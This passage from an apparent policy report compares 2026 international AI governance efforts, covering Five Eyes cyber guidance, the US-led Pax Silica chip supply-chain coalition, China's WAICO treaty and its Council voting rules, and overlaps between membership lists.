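An agency's signature does not commit the rest of its government. The heads of the Five Eyes agencies signed a statement on 22 June 2026 calling their partnership "deep and transparent", ten days after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The American signatories could share threat information and advice with their partners, but they could not promise them the best tools for acting on it. New Zealand's agency said the day after the statement that it was using frontier models, but did not name them.

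An agency can also lose influence at home while its name still appears on joint texts. CISA helped write the 2023 guidelines and signed all the texts that followed except the one on supply chains. Yet in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) found CISA missing from public discussion of the administration's new group on AI's cyber risks. Experts warned that without CISA the group could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators. If the White House gives the work to other officials, foreign agencies' usual American partner may no longer shape the policy.

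The American safety institute's mandate has changed with politics too. By October 2026 it was on at least its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It helped lead the network's pilot test under the Biden administration, but the published lists of participants in the next two exercises do not include the United States. The institute still works on safety, and in October 2026 it joined CISA and the NSA in issuing voluntary guidance for companies on containing models during tests. The guidance, which Johnson called the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject, has no foreign agency among its authors.

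States without a strong technical agency have little say in this cooperation. The network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. India announced an institute in January 2025 but is still not a member, so having one is not enough to join. Nigeria and Chile signed the 2023 guidelines, but no African or Latin American agency signed any of the five later texts listed above.

Anyone can download the guidance for free, so a ministry in Ghana can put the same clauses in its contracts as one in Canada. But the Ghanaian ministry cannot easily get help from the engineers who wrote them, and it has no vote on what the institutes test next. The ten-language exercise included Telugu and Farsi, whose speakers live mostly in India and Iran, only because the members chose them. ASEAN's planned safety network could fill part of this gap in South-East Asia.

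## How Pax Silica protects AI supply chains

The US State Department leads Pax Silica, a coalition whose name is Latin for "silicon peace". The coalition deals with what countries need to build and run AI systems: chips, minerals, energy, data centres and technical know-how. The cyber agencies, by contrast, advise organisations on protecting AI systems they already have.

### Why a single step gives a state leverage

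No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. An American company may design the chip, and a Taiwanese company may make it using Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. TSMC in Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest patterns. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics.

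A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that only one or a few suppliers can perform. Suppose one country makes all of a chemical that adds $5 to the cost of a $20,000 chip. If that country stops exporting it and chip factories hold two months' supply, production stops when that runs out. If a new plant elsewhere takes three years to build, the exporter can demand concessions for most of that time.

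A second supplier weakens the threat of an export cutoff. Suppose one country makes 60% of a chemical that factories need, and another makes 40% but could raise its output by half. If the larger supplier stopped exporting, the factories would still get 60% of what they need. But spare capacity costs money in normal years, and companies tend to buy from the cheapest source, so governments that want a second supplier may have to pay for it.

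Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, calls the danger "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The United States also uses chokepoints, by restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The coalition therefore aims partly to reduce China's leverage while preserving its members' own.

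### Who has signed what

Seven states signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists them as Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada, Taiwan, the EU and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

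Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed Pax Silica in January 2026. India followed on 20 February, the last day of the New Delhi AI summit. Indian opposition politicians had criticised the government because India was not a founder. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, wrote that India joined faster than expected, though its entry was not a complete surprise.

At the coalition's second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, governments also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the statement covers wider access to AI, faster development and better digital infrastructure. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that its signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The statement is therefore mainly about regulation, and a government can sign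 it without joining the coalition.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, founders | 12 December 2025 | 7 states |
| Pax Silica Declaration, later signatories | January to July 2026 | 18 more states, from Argentina to Sweden, and the EU |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 states |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 states: the founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates |

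It is unclear whether the Netherlands is a member of Pax Silica. It took part in the first summit without signing, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it as a member in June. But ITIF's total of 25 signatories in August adds up only if it excludes both the Netherlands and the EU. Dutch membership matters to a coalition about chips because the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment.

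### What the original declaration promises

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about two pages long and does not mention China. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted data centres and cable networks, and respond to unfair trade practices such as dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). They use verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "believe", and accept no duties with deadlines. The text has no entry criteria, voting rule, secretariat or reporting procedure.

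On protecting technology, the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies". This wording leaves export controls to each government. If a Japanese company wants to sell a chip-making chemical to a factory in China, Japan's trade ministry decides under Japanese law whether to grant a licence. American officials can urge the ministry to refuse, but Japan would not break the declaration by approving the sale.

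The United States has stronger tools outside the coalition. Its export rules cover some foreign products made with American technology, so a company in an allied country may have to obey them even if its own government disagrees. Pax Silica is non-binding and introduces no new chip policy, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* points out. It is probably most useful for persuading governments to adopt similar controls voluntarily.

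### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026, Helberg invited partners to a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco, where the first ten states to have signed the original declaration signed a new one, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They agreed that national security depends partly on economic security, and that they should work together to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure that supports AI, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

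The ten governments defined both things broadly. An AI-generated summary of the State Department's release, 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), lists what the definitions cover:

- sensitive technologies: software, materials and technical knowledge, along with the components, raw materials and manufacturing methods behind them
- critical infrastructure: ports, transport, logistics, communications, energy systems and digital platforms

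Under these definitions, a mirror inside a chip-making machine could count as sensitive, and so could the glass it is made from and an engineer's knowledge of how to align it. The port the machine is shipped from would count as infrastructure. Helberg says the definitions are this broad because the chip design, the equipment and the port may be in three different countries. But the signatories still have to decide which mirrors and ports to protect, which will be harder than agreeing on categories.

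The members plan to do some of this in five working groups. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists these as innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The groups on innovation and adoption are more about growth than protection. The technology security group could be the most useful if members compared their lists of controlled goods and found items that one country restricts and another sells freely.

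The declaration aims, among other things, to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Governments must therefore use their existing powers over exports, foreign investment and customs, or pass new laws.

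According to news reports, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted only the United States and nine others as signatories, and no later signatures are known.

### What members gain and give up

The most attractive promise in the original declaration is that signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. A government that joins can hope for chips, advanced models and investment. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* describes the coalition's vagueness as a temporary opportunity for Australia. An early member can try to shape the rules before larger economies settle them.

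The promise of access failed an early test in June 2026, when a US order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The order made no exception for the coalition's founding members, even though they had signed the declaration and the US had written to them of trusted partnership.

Members take on almost no legal obligations, but they may come under pressure to restrict trade with China. In June, Dutch officials and companies worried that further limits would reduce ASML's sales in China. China could also retaliate against a member's exports, even if that member had not followed every American request.

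Joining Pax Silica is in tension with the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology. The EU moved to join two weeks after announcing those plans, and France had called the pact colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. The European Commission says in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation contributes to the EU's technological sovereignty. This is plausible for minerals, where new partners would reduce dependence on China, but less so for advanced chips and models, where the partner Europe depends on most is the United States.

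Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the EU joined without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. Its claim that the EU "bound itself" is overstated, because the declaration creates no legal duty. Its complaint about the lack of scrutiny is stronger. Because a political commitment is not binding, governments can often make one without asking a parliament, even if it later influences their laws.

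### Projects in the Philippines and Panama

The coalition's first infrastructure project is a 16.2 km² industrial zone in New Clark City in the Philippines, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Supporters hope it will bring better-paid work in chip and electronics manufacturing, but farmers' groups fear losing their land.

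The two governments also disagreed about whose law would apply. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors.

*US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the project when the ten governments signed their declaration in San Francisco. The Philippines, which had joined the coalition in April and had the most visible local burdens, did not sign the declaration, the newest text about industrial hubs.

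In Panama, the State Department wants to fund a cargo-checking platform called the Silicon Highway. Suppose a shipper's record lists 1,000 AI chips but the customs declaration lists 900. The software would compare the documents and flag the crate for inspection. Cargo from trusted shippers could pass faster. Cryptographic verification would show whether anyone had altered a record, but not whether someone had swapped the chips inside the crate. Customs officers would still decide under national law.

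If it works, the platform could spread a security practice more effectively than a declaration could, because companies that want their cargo to move quickly would have a commercial reason to keep verifiable records. The platform would also need a way to correct mistakes, since a false alarm could delay a shipment or cause a company to lose its trusted status.

Funding for these plans is uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that searched US government records, could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or officials had spent. The department invited bids for the cargo platform on 12 August and closed the competition eight days later. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed total funding of $0. By 17 November Bureaucracy Times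 had found no confirmed winner, though one may exist.

Helberg also lists a training programme with Stanford University among the practical results in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. He announced most of these projects between April and August, too recently to expect a working factory, and none has yet given a member a new source of chips or minerals.

### Flexible or merely vague?

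CEPA's *Pax Silica*, an early critique from a Washington think tank, found the entry criteria unclear and the commitments vague, and doubted that "America First" was a good basis for an alliance. It also noted that Taiwan and the Netherlands were only guests and that Germany was absent. Germany has since signed, but Taiwan, which makes most of the chips the coalition exists to secure, has not.

Canada attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest but has not signed, and Mexico is not a member either. Canada has large mineral reserves, and factories in Mexico assemble many of the servers in American data centres. Paraguay and El Salvador, which have much smaller parts in the AI supply chain, are members. This mix of members supports the criticism that the coalition lacks focus, although a broad membership could help it find new mines, energy and factory sites.

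Helberg answers that the coalition is "very flexible" and a "two-way street" in which members help to set priorities. Flexibility does suit construction projects, since Japan and the Philippines could build a factory together without waiting for 23 other governments to agree. A binding treaty might have taken years.

A non-binding text suits export controls much less well. If five countries make a machine part and four refuse to sell it to a rival, the rival can still buy from the fifth, which may also gain the other four's customers. Each country will hesitate to refuse unless it trusts the others to refuse too. A non-binding text with no reporting procedure gives them little reason to trust each other, so the critics' argument is stronger here.

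The United States has not yet changed any of its own policies at a partner's request, which makes Helberg's "two-way street" harder to believe. So far American officials have convened the summits, announced new members and proposed most of the funding. Pax Silica's dependence on one sponsor is risky, as the stalled US-led declaration on military AI shows.

### China's response and the missing UN link

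On 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not divide it by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to 金融界. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

The charge of exclusivity is fair, because the coalition is explicitly for trusted partners and has no procedure for China to become one. "Blockading" is too strong a word for Pax Silica, whose text restricts no trade, though it fits the separate American chip controls better. China also restricts exports of minerals that chipmakers need, and it leads its own organisation, WAICO. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica.

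The Pax Silica Declaration mentions no UN body, and the coalition has no known link to a UN process. The coalition does not duplicate any UN process either, because the UN's mandates on military and civilian AI do not cover protecting chips. A country that loses access to chips because of coordinated export controls can complain in the General Assembly, but no UN body on AI is responsible for settling the dispute.

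## How China builds its own organisations for AI governance

Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement is a treaty, so members will have votes in a council and pay contributions. It covers only civilian AI and needs more ratifications before it takes effect. Unlike the Pax Silica Declaration, it refers to the UN and its work on AI.

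### From an initiative to a treaty

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short, non-binding statement of principles, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, traces WAICO to two of these principles: respect for each state's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the idea that countries should develop AI as a global public good under the UN. In the initiative, China also asked governments, especially those of major powers, to be prudent and responsible with military AI. It did not define prudence, but this request was closer to a norm for armed forces than anything in WAICO's agreement.

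Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China also published its Global AI Governance Action Plan that day. Most of the plan's 13 points are about development, such as computing infrastructure, data and training. One point, on safety, suggests that countries test AI systems for risks and share information about threats. The plan sets no deadlines and doesn't assign these tasks to any particular government.

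Xi promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. By June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) by CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University. But before the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join, TNW reported in *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

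China went from proposing WAICO to a signed treaty in less than a year, while the Council of Europe spent about five years on its AI treaty. China's task was somewhat easier, because WAICO's founders mainly had to agree on how to run an organisation, whereas the European negotiators had to agree on what governments must do when AI affects people's rights.

### Who signed

Eight more states signed two weeks after the ceremony, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table lists Russia under Asia, as SESEC does.

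| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
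| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

On 9 November, China's foreign ministry referred to 38 founding members but did not name the latest one (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Singapore is also reported to be a member but is not among the 37 in the table, so it may be the 38th.

The 37 states have close to half the world's territory, because they include Russia, China and Brazil. They have about two-fifths of its population, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. A Chinese science exchange centre quoted by SESEC estimates both shares at nearly half, which is too high for population.

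No G7 or EU country is on the list. India is not on it either, although it belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, two groups in which China has a leading role. India joined Pax Silica in February.

### How the Council would vote

SESEC cites a copy of the agreement on the Digital Watch website. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed its articles (Magliveras, 2026). Several practical points remain unsettled, partly because the Council must write its own rules once the agreement is in force.

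| Subject | What the agreement provides | Not settled in public |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | A Council of member states takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out | Who will lead them, and what powers the Council's chairperson will have |
| Joining | Any state may apply, and the Council approves applications | Grounds for refusing an application |
| Observers | The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations | What observers may do at meetings |
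| Money | Members pay annual contributions, and outsiders may give money with the Council's approval | The size of the budget and each member's share |
| Entry into force | Three states must ratify | When the remaining ratifications will come |

The Council can take decisions only when two-thirds of all its members are present. It must first try to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Unlike in the CCW, no single state, including China, has a veto.

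The smallest number of votes that could carry a proposal depends on how many states have ratified. These figures assume that nobody abstains.

| Members | Needed for a valid meeting | Votes to pass a proposal at the smallest valid meeting | Votes to pass it if every member attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

At a thinly attended meeting, 18 of the 38 members, less than half, could therefore outvote eight. If everyone came, 13 votes against would block any proposal, including one from China. China would need 12 allies to block a proposal it disliked.

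Magliveras worries about the period just after the third ratification. If China, Laos and Kazakhstan ratified first, China and Laos could hold a valid meeting without Kazakhstan and adopt a decision together. Magliveras says that even one vote would be enough, but one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds, so this could happen only if the other state abstained.

Early members could use this period to adopt the Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations before most signatories have ratified. A government that ratified two years later would join an organisation whose working practices, and perhaps senior staff, others had already chosen. The other signatories can reduce this risk by ratifying quickly, or the early members can postpone the important rules until more states have joined.

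China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. No other ratification is known, so the agreement appears to be two short of the three it needs. Three is a very low requirement for an organisation with 38 prospective members, so WAICO can probably start soon, but its start will show little about how committed the other signatories are.

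### Who pays

WAICO will base its members' financial contributions on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling, but one attraction may be that Lesotho and Togo would pay very little under it.

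WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and may earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not restrict or distort the organisation's purposes. If a Chinese cloud company offered free computing time for a training course, for instance, the Council would have to decide whether the offer would turn the course into an advertisement. Members whose universities cannot afford the computers would find the offer hard to refuse.

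A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes any unpaid contributions. Membership therefore binds a government more strongly than endorsing a REAIM text or signing the Pax Silica Declaration, but it does not commit the government to any particular way of building or using AI.

### What China offers and what members promise

At the launch, China offered 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. It also plans to work with groups including ASEAN, the African Union, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation on centres for applying AI, and will install its Mazu weather warning system in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service. These are China's own promises, and WAICO's members do not have to match them.

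China offers 1,000 training places a year. If WAICO's other 37 members shared them equally, each would get about 27, or fewer if China also invited people from countries outside the organisation. Training 27 officials a year could make a real difference to a small ministry, but the number is tiny for Indonesia or Brazil, so those governments probably joined for other reasons.

Some of this work could improve security. For example, an official who learns to test a model could discover that a supplier's chatbot leaks patients' records. But WAICO's members have not promised that their ministries will buy only models that have been tested, and the agreement is not known to include anything like the pledge that companies made in Seoul to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

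The agreement's purposes include jointly addressing AI's risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". WAICO is also meant to align members' governance rules and technical standards, so its Council could recommend, for example, a common way to test whether models can help with cyber attacks. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, but the functions he describes do not obviously give it that power, since they involve coordinating rules and building consensus rather than imposing law.

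Another function is to encourage open-source development, in which developers publish software or models for others to use and change. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the Shanghai conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and China's free models already provide some of that access. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed the risk of relying on a foreign company to keep a service running, which a government can avoid by downloading a model. But nobody can recall the weights of a published model if it turns out to help people make weapons. WAICO has not announced a policy on which models are too dangerous to publish.

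Article 3 of the WAICO agreement limits the organisation to civilian uses of AI. This allows Brazil, Russia and China to take part together despite serious disagreements over military AI. Brazil wants a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia opposes one, and China declined to endorse even the voluntary REAIM text of 2026.

### Close to the UN but not part of it

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its functions include promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI, and SESEC lists support for the UN as one of WAICO's three work priorities.

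WAICO is nevertheless outside the UN system. The General Assembly did not create it and will not choose its leaders or approve its budget. The founding text lets WAICO work with other international organisations, so it could later sign a cooperation agreement with the UN, but this would not give the UN authority over it. A promise to follow the UN Charter's purposes adds little, because the Charter already binds nearly all WAICO's members as UN members.

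This is a change from 2023, when China's initiative supported discussing an international AI body within the UN framework. At the UN, China would have had to negotiate with the United States, which argued against heavy regulation at the Global Dialogue in July, TNW reported. By inviting only willing states, China could settle the text, headquarters and timetable much faster. This goes beyond forum shopping, since China built a new forum when it could have used an existing one.

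The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This friendly remark about WAICO's origin does not make it a UN body or amount to a call for states to join. Guterres also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. A Chinese official could take this as criticism of Silicon Valley and the G7, but it applies equally to an organisation that one state dominates.

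The UN is also doing some of the same work. Guterres said in Shanghai that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for building AI skills, and that the UN would soon propose a development fund for AI. A ministry in Zambia might therefore have to apply to the UN, WAICO and China's own programme for similar courses. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, describes AI governance as badly fragmented and presents a new organisation as the remedy. WAICO could reduce the fragmentation if it replaced some of the smaller programmes, but so far China has added it alongside them.

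### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) had set out similar positions before WAICO existed. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a separate leaders' statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The statement puts the UN at the centre of global AI governance and is mostly about development, access to technology and each state's right to make its own rules. Magliveras notes that a Russian expert group has suggested WAICO grew out of this statement. The ideas are close, though China had already published most of them in 2023.

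China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the SCO in 2001 as a security organisation, and its members cooperate against terrorism and hold joint military exercises. But in the declaration from their September 2025 meeting in Tianjin, its leaders said little about military uses of AI. They stressed every country's equal right to develop and use AI, and mentioned risks and safety only in general terms.

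Neither text limits what an army may do with AI. Both groups work by consensus, and their members disagree about how far such limits should go. All ten SCO members except India have signed WAICO's agreement, so China can also use WAICO to pursue the SCO's ideas on AI without India's consent.

Emphasising the UN suits these groups because most of their members have a vote in the General Assembly but do not belong to the G7 or the OECD. It also puts few constraints on them, since the Assembly cannot bind them and Russia and China have vetoes in the Security Council.

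### A voice for developing countries or a channel for Chinese standards

China has a fairly strong case when it presents WAICO as a response to calls from developing countries. Most African governments have no say in the G7 or the network of AI safety institutes, but Lesotho will have the same vote as China in WAICO.

An equal vote gives members less influence if one member prepares all the proposals. An Asian diplomat told Reuters, according to TNW, that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind". The word "portrays" leaves open whether those countries would choose that message themselves. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and asks whether they will shape common rules or adopt Chinese ones.

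Technical standards are a likely route for such influence. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account by a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising standards first among WAICO's main functions. Suppose the Council recommends a common test for software that reads chest X-rays, based on a draft by Chinese engineers. Zambia's health ministry has no test of its own, so it copies this one into its tender and gains a safety check it could not have written. A Chinese supplier's product already passes, while a Brazilian or American supplier has to spend six months adapting its own.

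The EU and NATO spread their own standards in much the same way, so doing so is not in itself evidence of bad faith. It matters more whether the test is good, whether other members can change it, and whether suppliers from any country can pass it. A poor test might check that a diagnostic system keeps its data inside the country but not whether it misses tumours.

The shift in China's stated priorities fits the first reading better. When China proposed the organisation, Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November 2026 the ministry was stressing practical cooperation and skills for developing countries. But training can spread standards too, because engineers tend to recommend the tools they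 learned on.

Chinese experts know that outsiders are suspicious. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, discusses whether Americans see WAICO as "a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good". It could easily be both. For example, a Central Asian government may knowingly accept Chinese standards in return for training and cheap models, and may be better off as a result.

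WAICO has no decisions to judge yet, but several things would help to settle the argument once it starts work:

- Budget and staff: if China pays most of the costs and its nationals hold most of the senior posts, the equal votes will matter less.
- Changed drafts: if Brazil or Kenya can rewrite a Chinese proposal, or the Council adopts a rule that Chinese companies dislike, members have real influence.
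- Open courses and projects: a course that teaches people to compare models from several countries serves them better than one that teaches a single company's products. The same goes for WAICO's planned platform for matching members' needs with suppliers.

Members' behaviour in other standards bodies would be the best evidence of Beijing's influence, but it needs to be compared with that of similar countries outside WAICO. Suppose WAICO members backed 50% of China's proposals at the International Telecommunication Union before joining and 80% five years later, while similar non-members went from 50% to 75%. Membership would then explain only about five of the 30 percentage points. Even those five might not be due to membership, because governments that were already moving closer to China are more likely to have joined.

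## How membership and scope compare

NATO has 32 members, 45 states have endorsed the latest REAIM text, and 38 have signed WAICO's founding agreement, but these figures are not directly comparable. Each NATO member joined a defence pact with the consent of every existing ally, whereas a foreign ministry can endorse the REAIM text on its country's behalf without changing what its army does.

In the table below, "military use" means armed forces' use of AI, "dangerous models" means harm from frontier models, and "protecting AI" means securing AI systems, model weights and chips.

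| Body | Members | Who may join | Decision rule | Legal force | AI security covered | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 32 | States that every ally accepts | Consensus | Political commitment | Military use | Self-assessment |
| European Union | 27 | European states that every member accepts | Majority of states and population, plus Parliament | Binding law | Dangerous models, protecting AI | Investigations and fines |
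| Council of Europe treaty | 21 signatories, 1 ratification | States that negotiated it; later, others by invitation | Consensus on rules of procedure | Binding once five ratify | Little; mainly human rights | Report within two years of joining |
| ASEAN | 11 | South-East Asian states that every member accepts | Consensus | Voluntary | Military use and dangerous models, both lightly | None |
| African Union | 55 | African states | Consensus, then two-thirds, in its Peace and Security Council | Recommendations so far | Military use | Reports from AU officials |
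| REAIM | 45 for the 2026 text | Governments that support the text | Host drafts, each state decides for itself | Political commitment | Military use | None |
| G7 code of conduct | 7 and the EU | Closed, but 66 countries and regions are in its Friends Group | Consensus | Voluntary for companies | Dangerous models, protecting AI | Unverified company reports |
| AI summits | Nearly 90 for the 2026 text | Governments and organisations that support the text | Each decides for itself | Political commitment | Dangerous models at first, now mostly access to AI | None for governments |
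| AI measurement network | 10 | Having a safety institute is not enough | Voluntary cooperation | None | Dangerous models | Joint tests |
| Five Eyes cyber guidance | 5 countries, plus others for some texts | Agencies that work with the authors | Each agency decides for itself | Advice | Protecting AI | None |
| Pax Silica | 25 and the EU; 10 for the San Francisco Declaration | "Trusted partners" | No voting rule | Political commitment | Protecting AI | Working groups, no reports |
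| WAICO | 38 signatories, 1 ratification | States its Council approves | Consensus, then two-thirds | Binding once three ratify | Dangerous models, in general terms | Not settled |

So far, only the EU can punish a company for breaking a rule on frontier models, but it has no such power over armies. The bodies that cover military use all rely on promises or recommendations.

The texts that are easiest to join have the weakest follow-up, partly because a host who wants 60 signatures cannot also ask for inspections. But a small membership does not guarantee strict checks. The G7 has only seven member states, yet nobody verifies the reports companies write under its code.

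### How far the memberships overlap

A simple way to measure the overlap between two lists of states is to divide the number of states on both lists by the number on at least one. The result is 0 if the lists share no states and 1 if they are identical.

On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. Five of them (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) are also among the 45 states on REAIM's list. The two lists contain 50 different states in total, so 10% of the states appear on both.

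The highest possible figure for lists of 10 and 45 is only 0.22, so this one is not as low as it sounds. A comparison with chance is more informative. Ten countries picked at random from the UN's 193 members would include, on average, about 2.3 from the REAIM list (10 × 45/193).

| Lists | States on both | States on at least one | Overlap | Shared states expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
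| San Francisco and REAIM | 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| WAICO and REAIM | 4 | 78 | 0.05 | 8.6 |
| WAICO and San Francisco | 0 | 47 | 0 | 1.9 |
| NATO and REAIM | 24 | 53 | 0.45 | 7.5 |

The WAICO figures use the 37 signatories that SESEC names. Four of them (Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal) also endorsed the REAIM text. If the unnamed 38th signatory is Singapore, WAICO's overlap rises to 0.06 with REAIM and 0.02 with the San Francisco group.

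WAICO and REAIM share less than half as many states as expected by chance, which suggests that they draw on different circles of governments. WAICO and the San Francisco group have no states in common, but this is weaker evidence of rival blocs. Ten randomly chosen states would include no WAICO signatory about 11% of the time, and Singapore's membership would create an overlap.

Over half of REAIM's endorsers are NATO allies, which had already accepted similar principles. REAIM probably adds the most for the other 21 endorsers, such as Ghana and Chile.

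The San Francisco figure would rise to 0.16 if Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden signed, since all three are on the REAIM list. According to news reports, they were expected to sign in November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition three days before the ceremony. Some EU governments feared that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). It also reports that the signatories have no common list of technologies to control.

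### What the counts cannot show

The results depend heavily on how one counts the EU. News reports identify 23 of the 25 states in the wider Pax Silica coalition, not counting the Netherlands, whose membership is unclear. The 23 include Chile and Panama, which are listed as joining in June in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). Thirteen of the 23 are on the REAIM list, an overlap of 13/55, or 0.24. Including the Netherlands, which is also on the list, would make it 14/55, or 0.25. The EU has also signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Counting its signature for all 27 members would raise the overlap to 0.52, but it would also count France as a supporter, although France called the pact colonisation.

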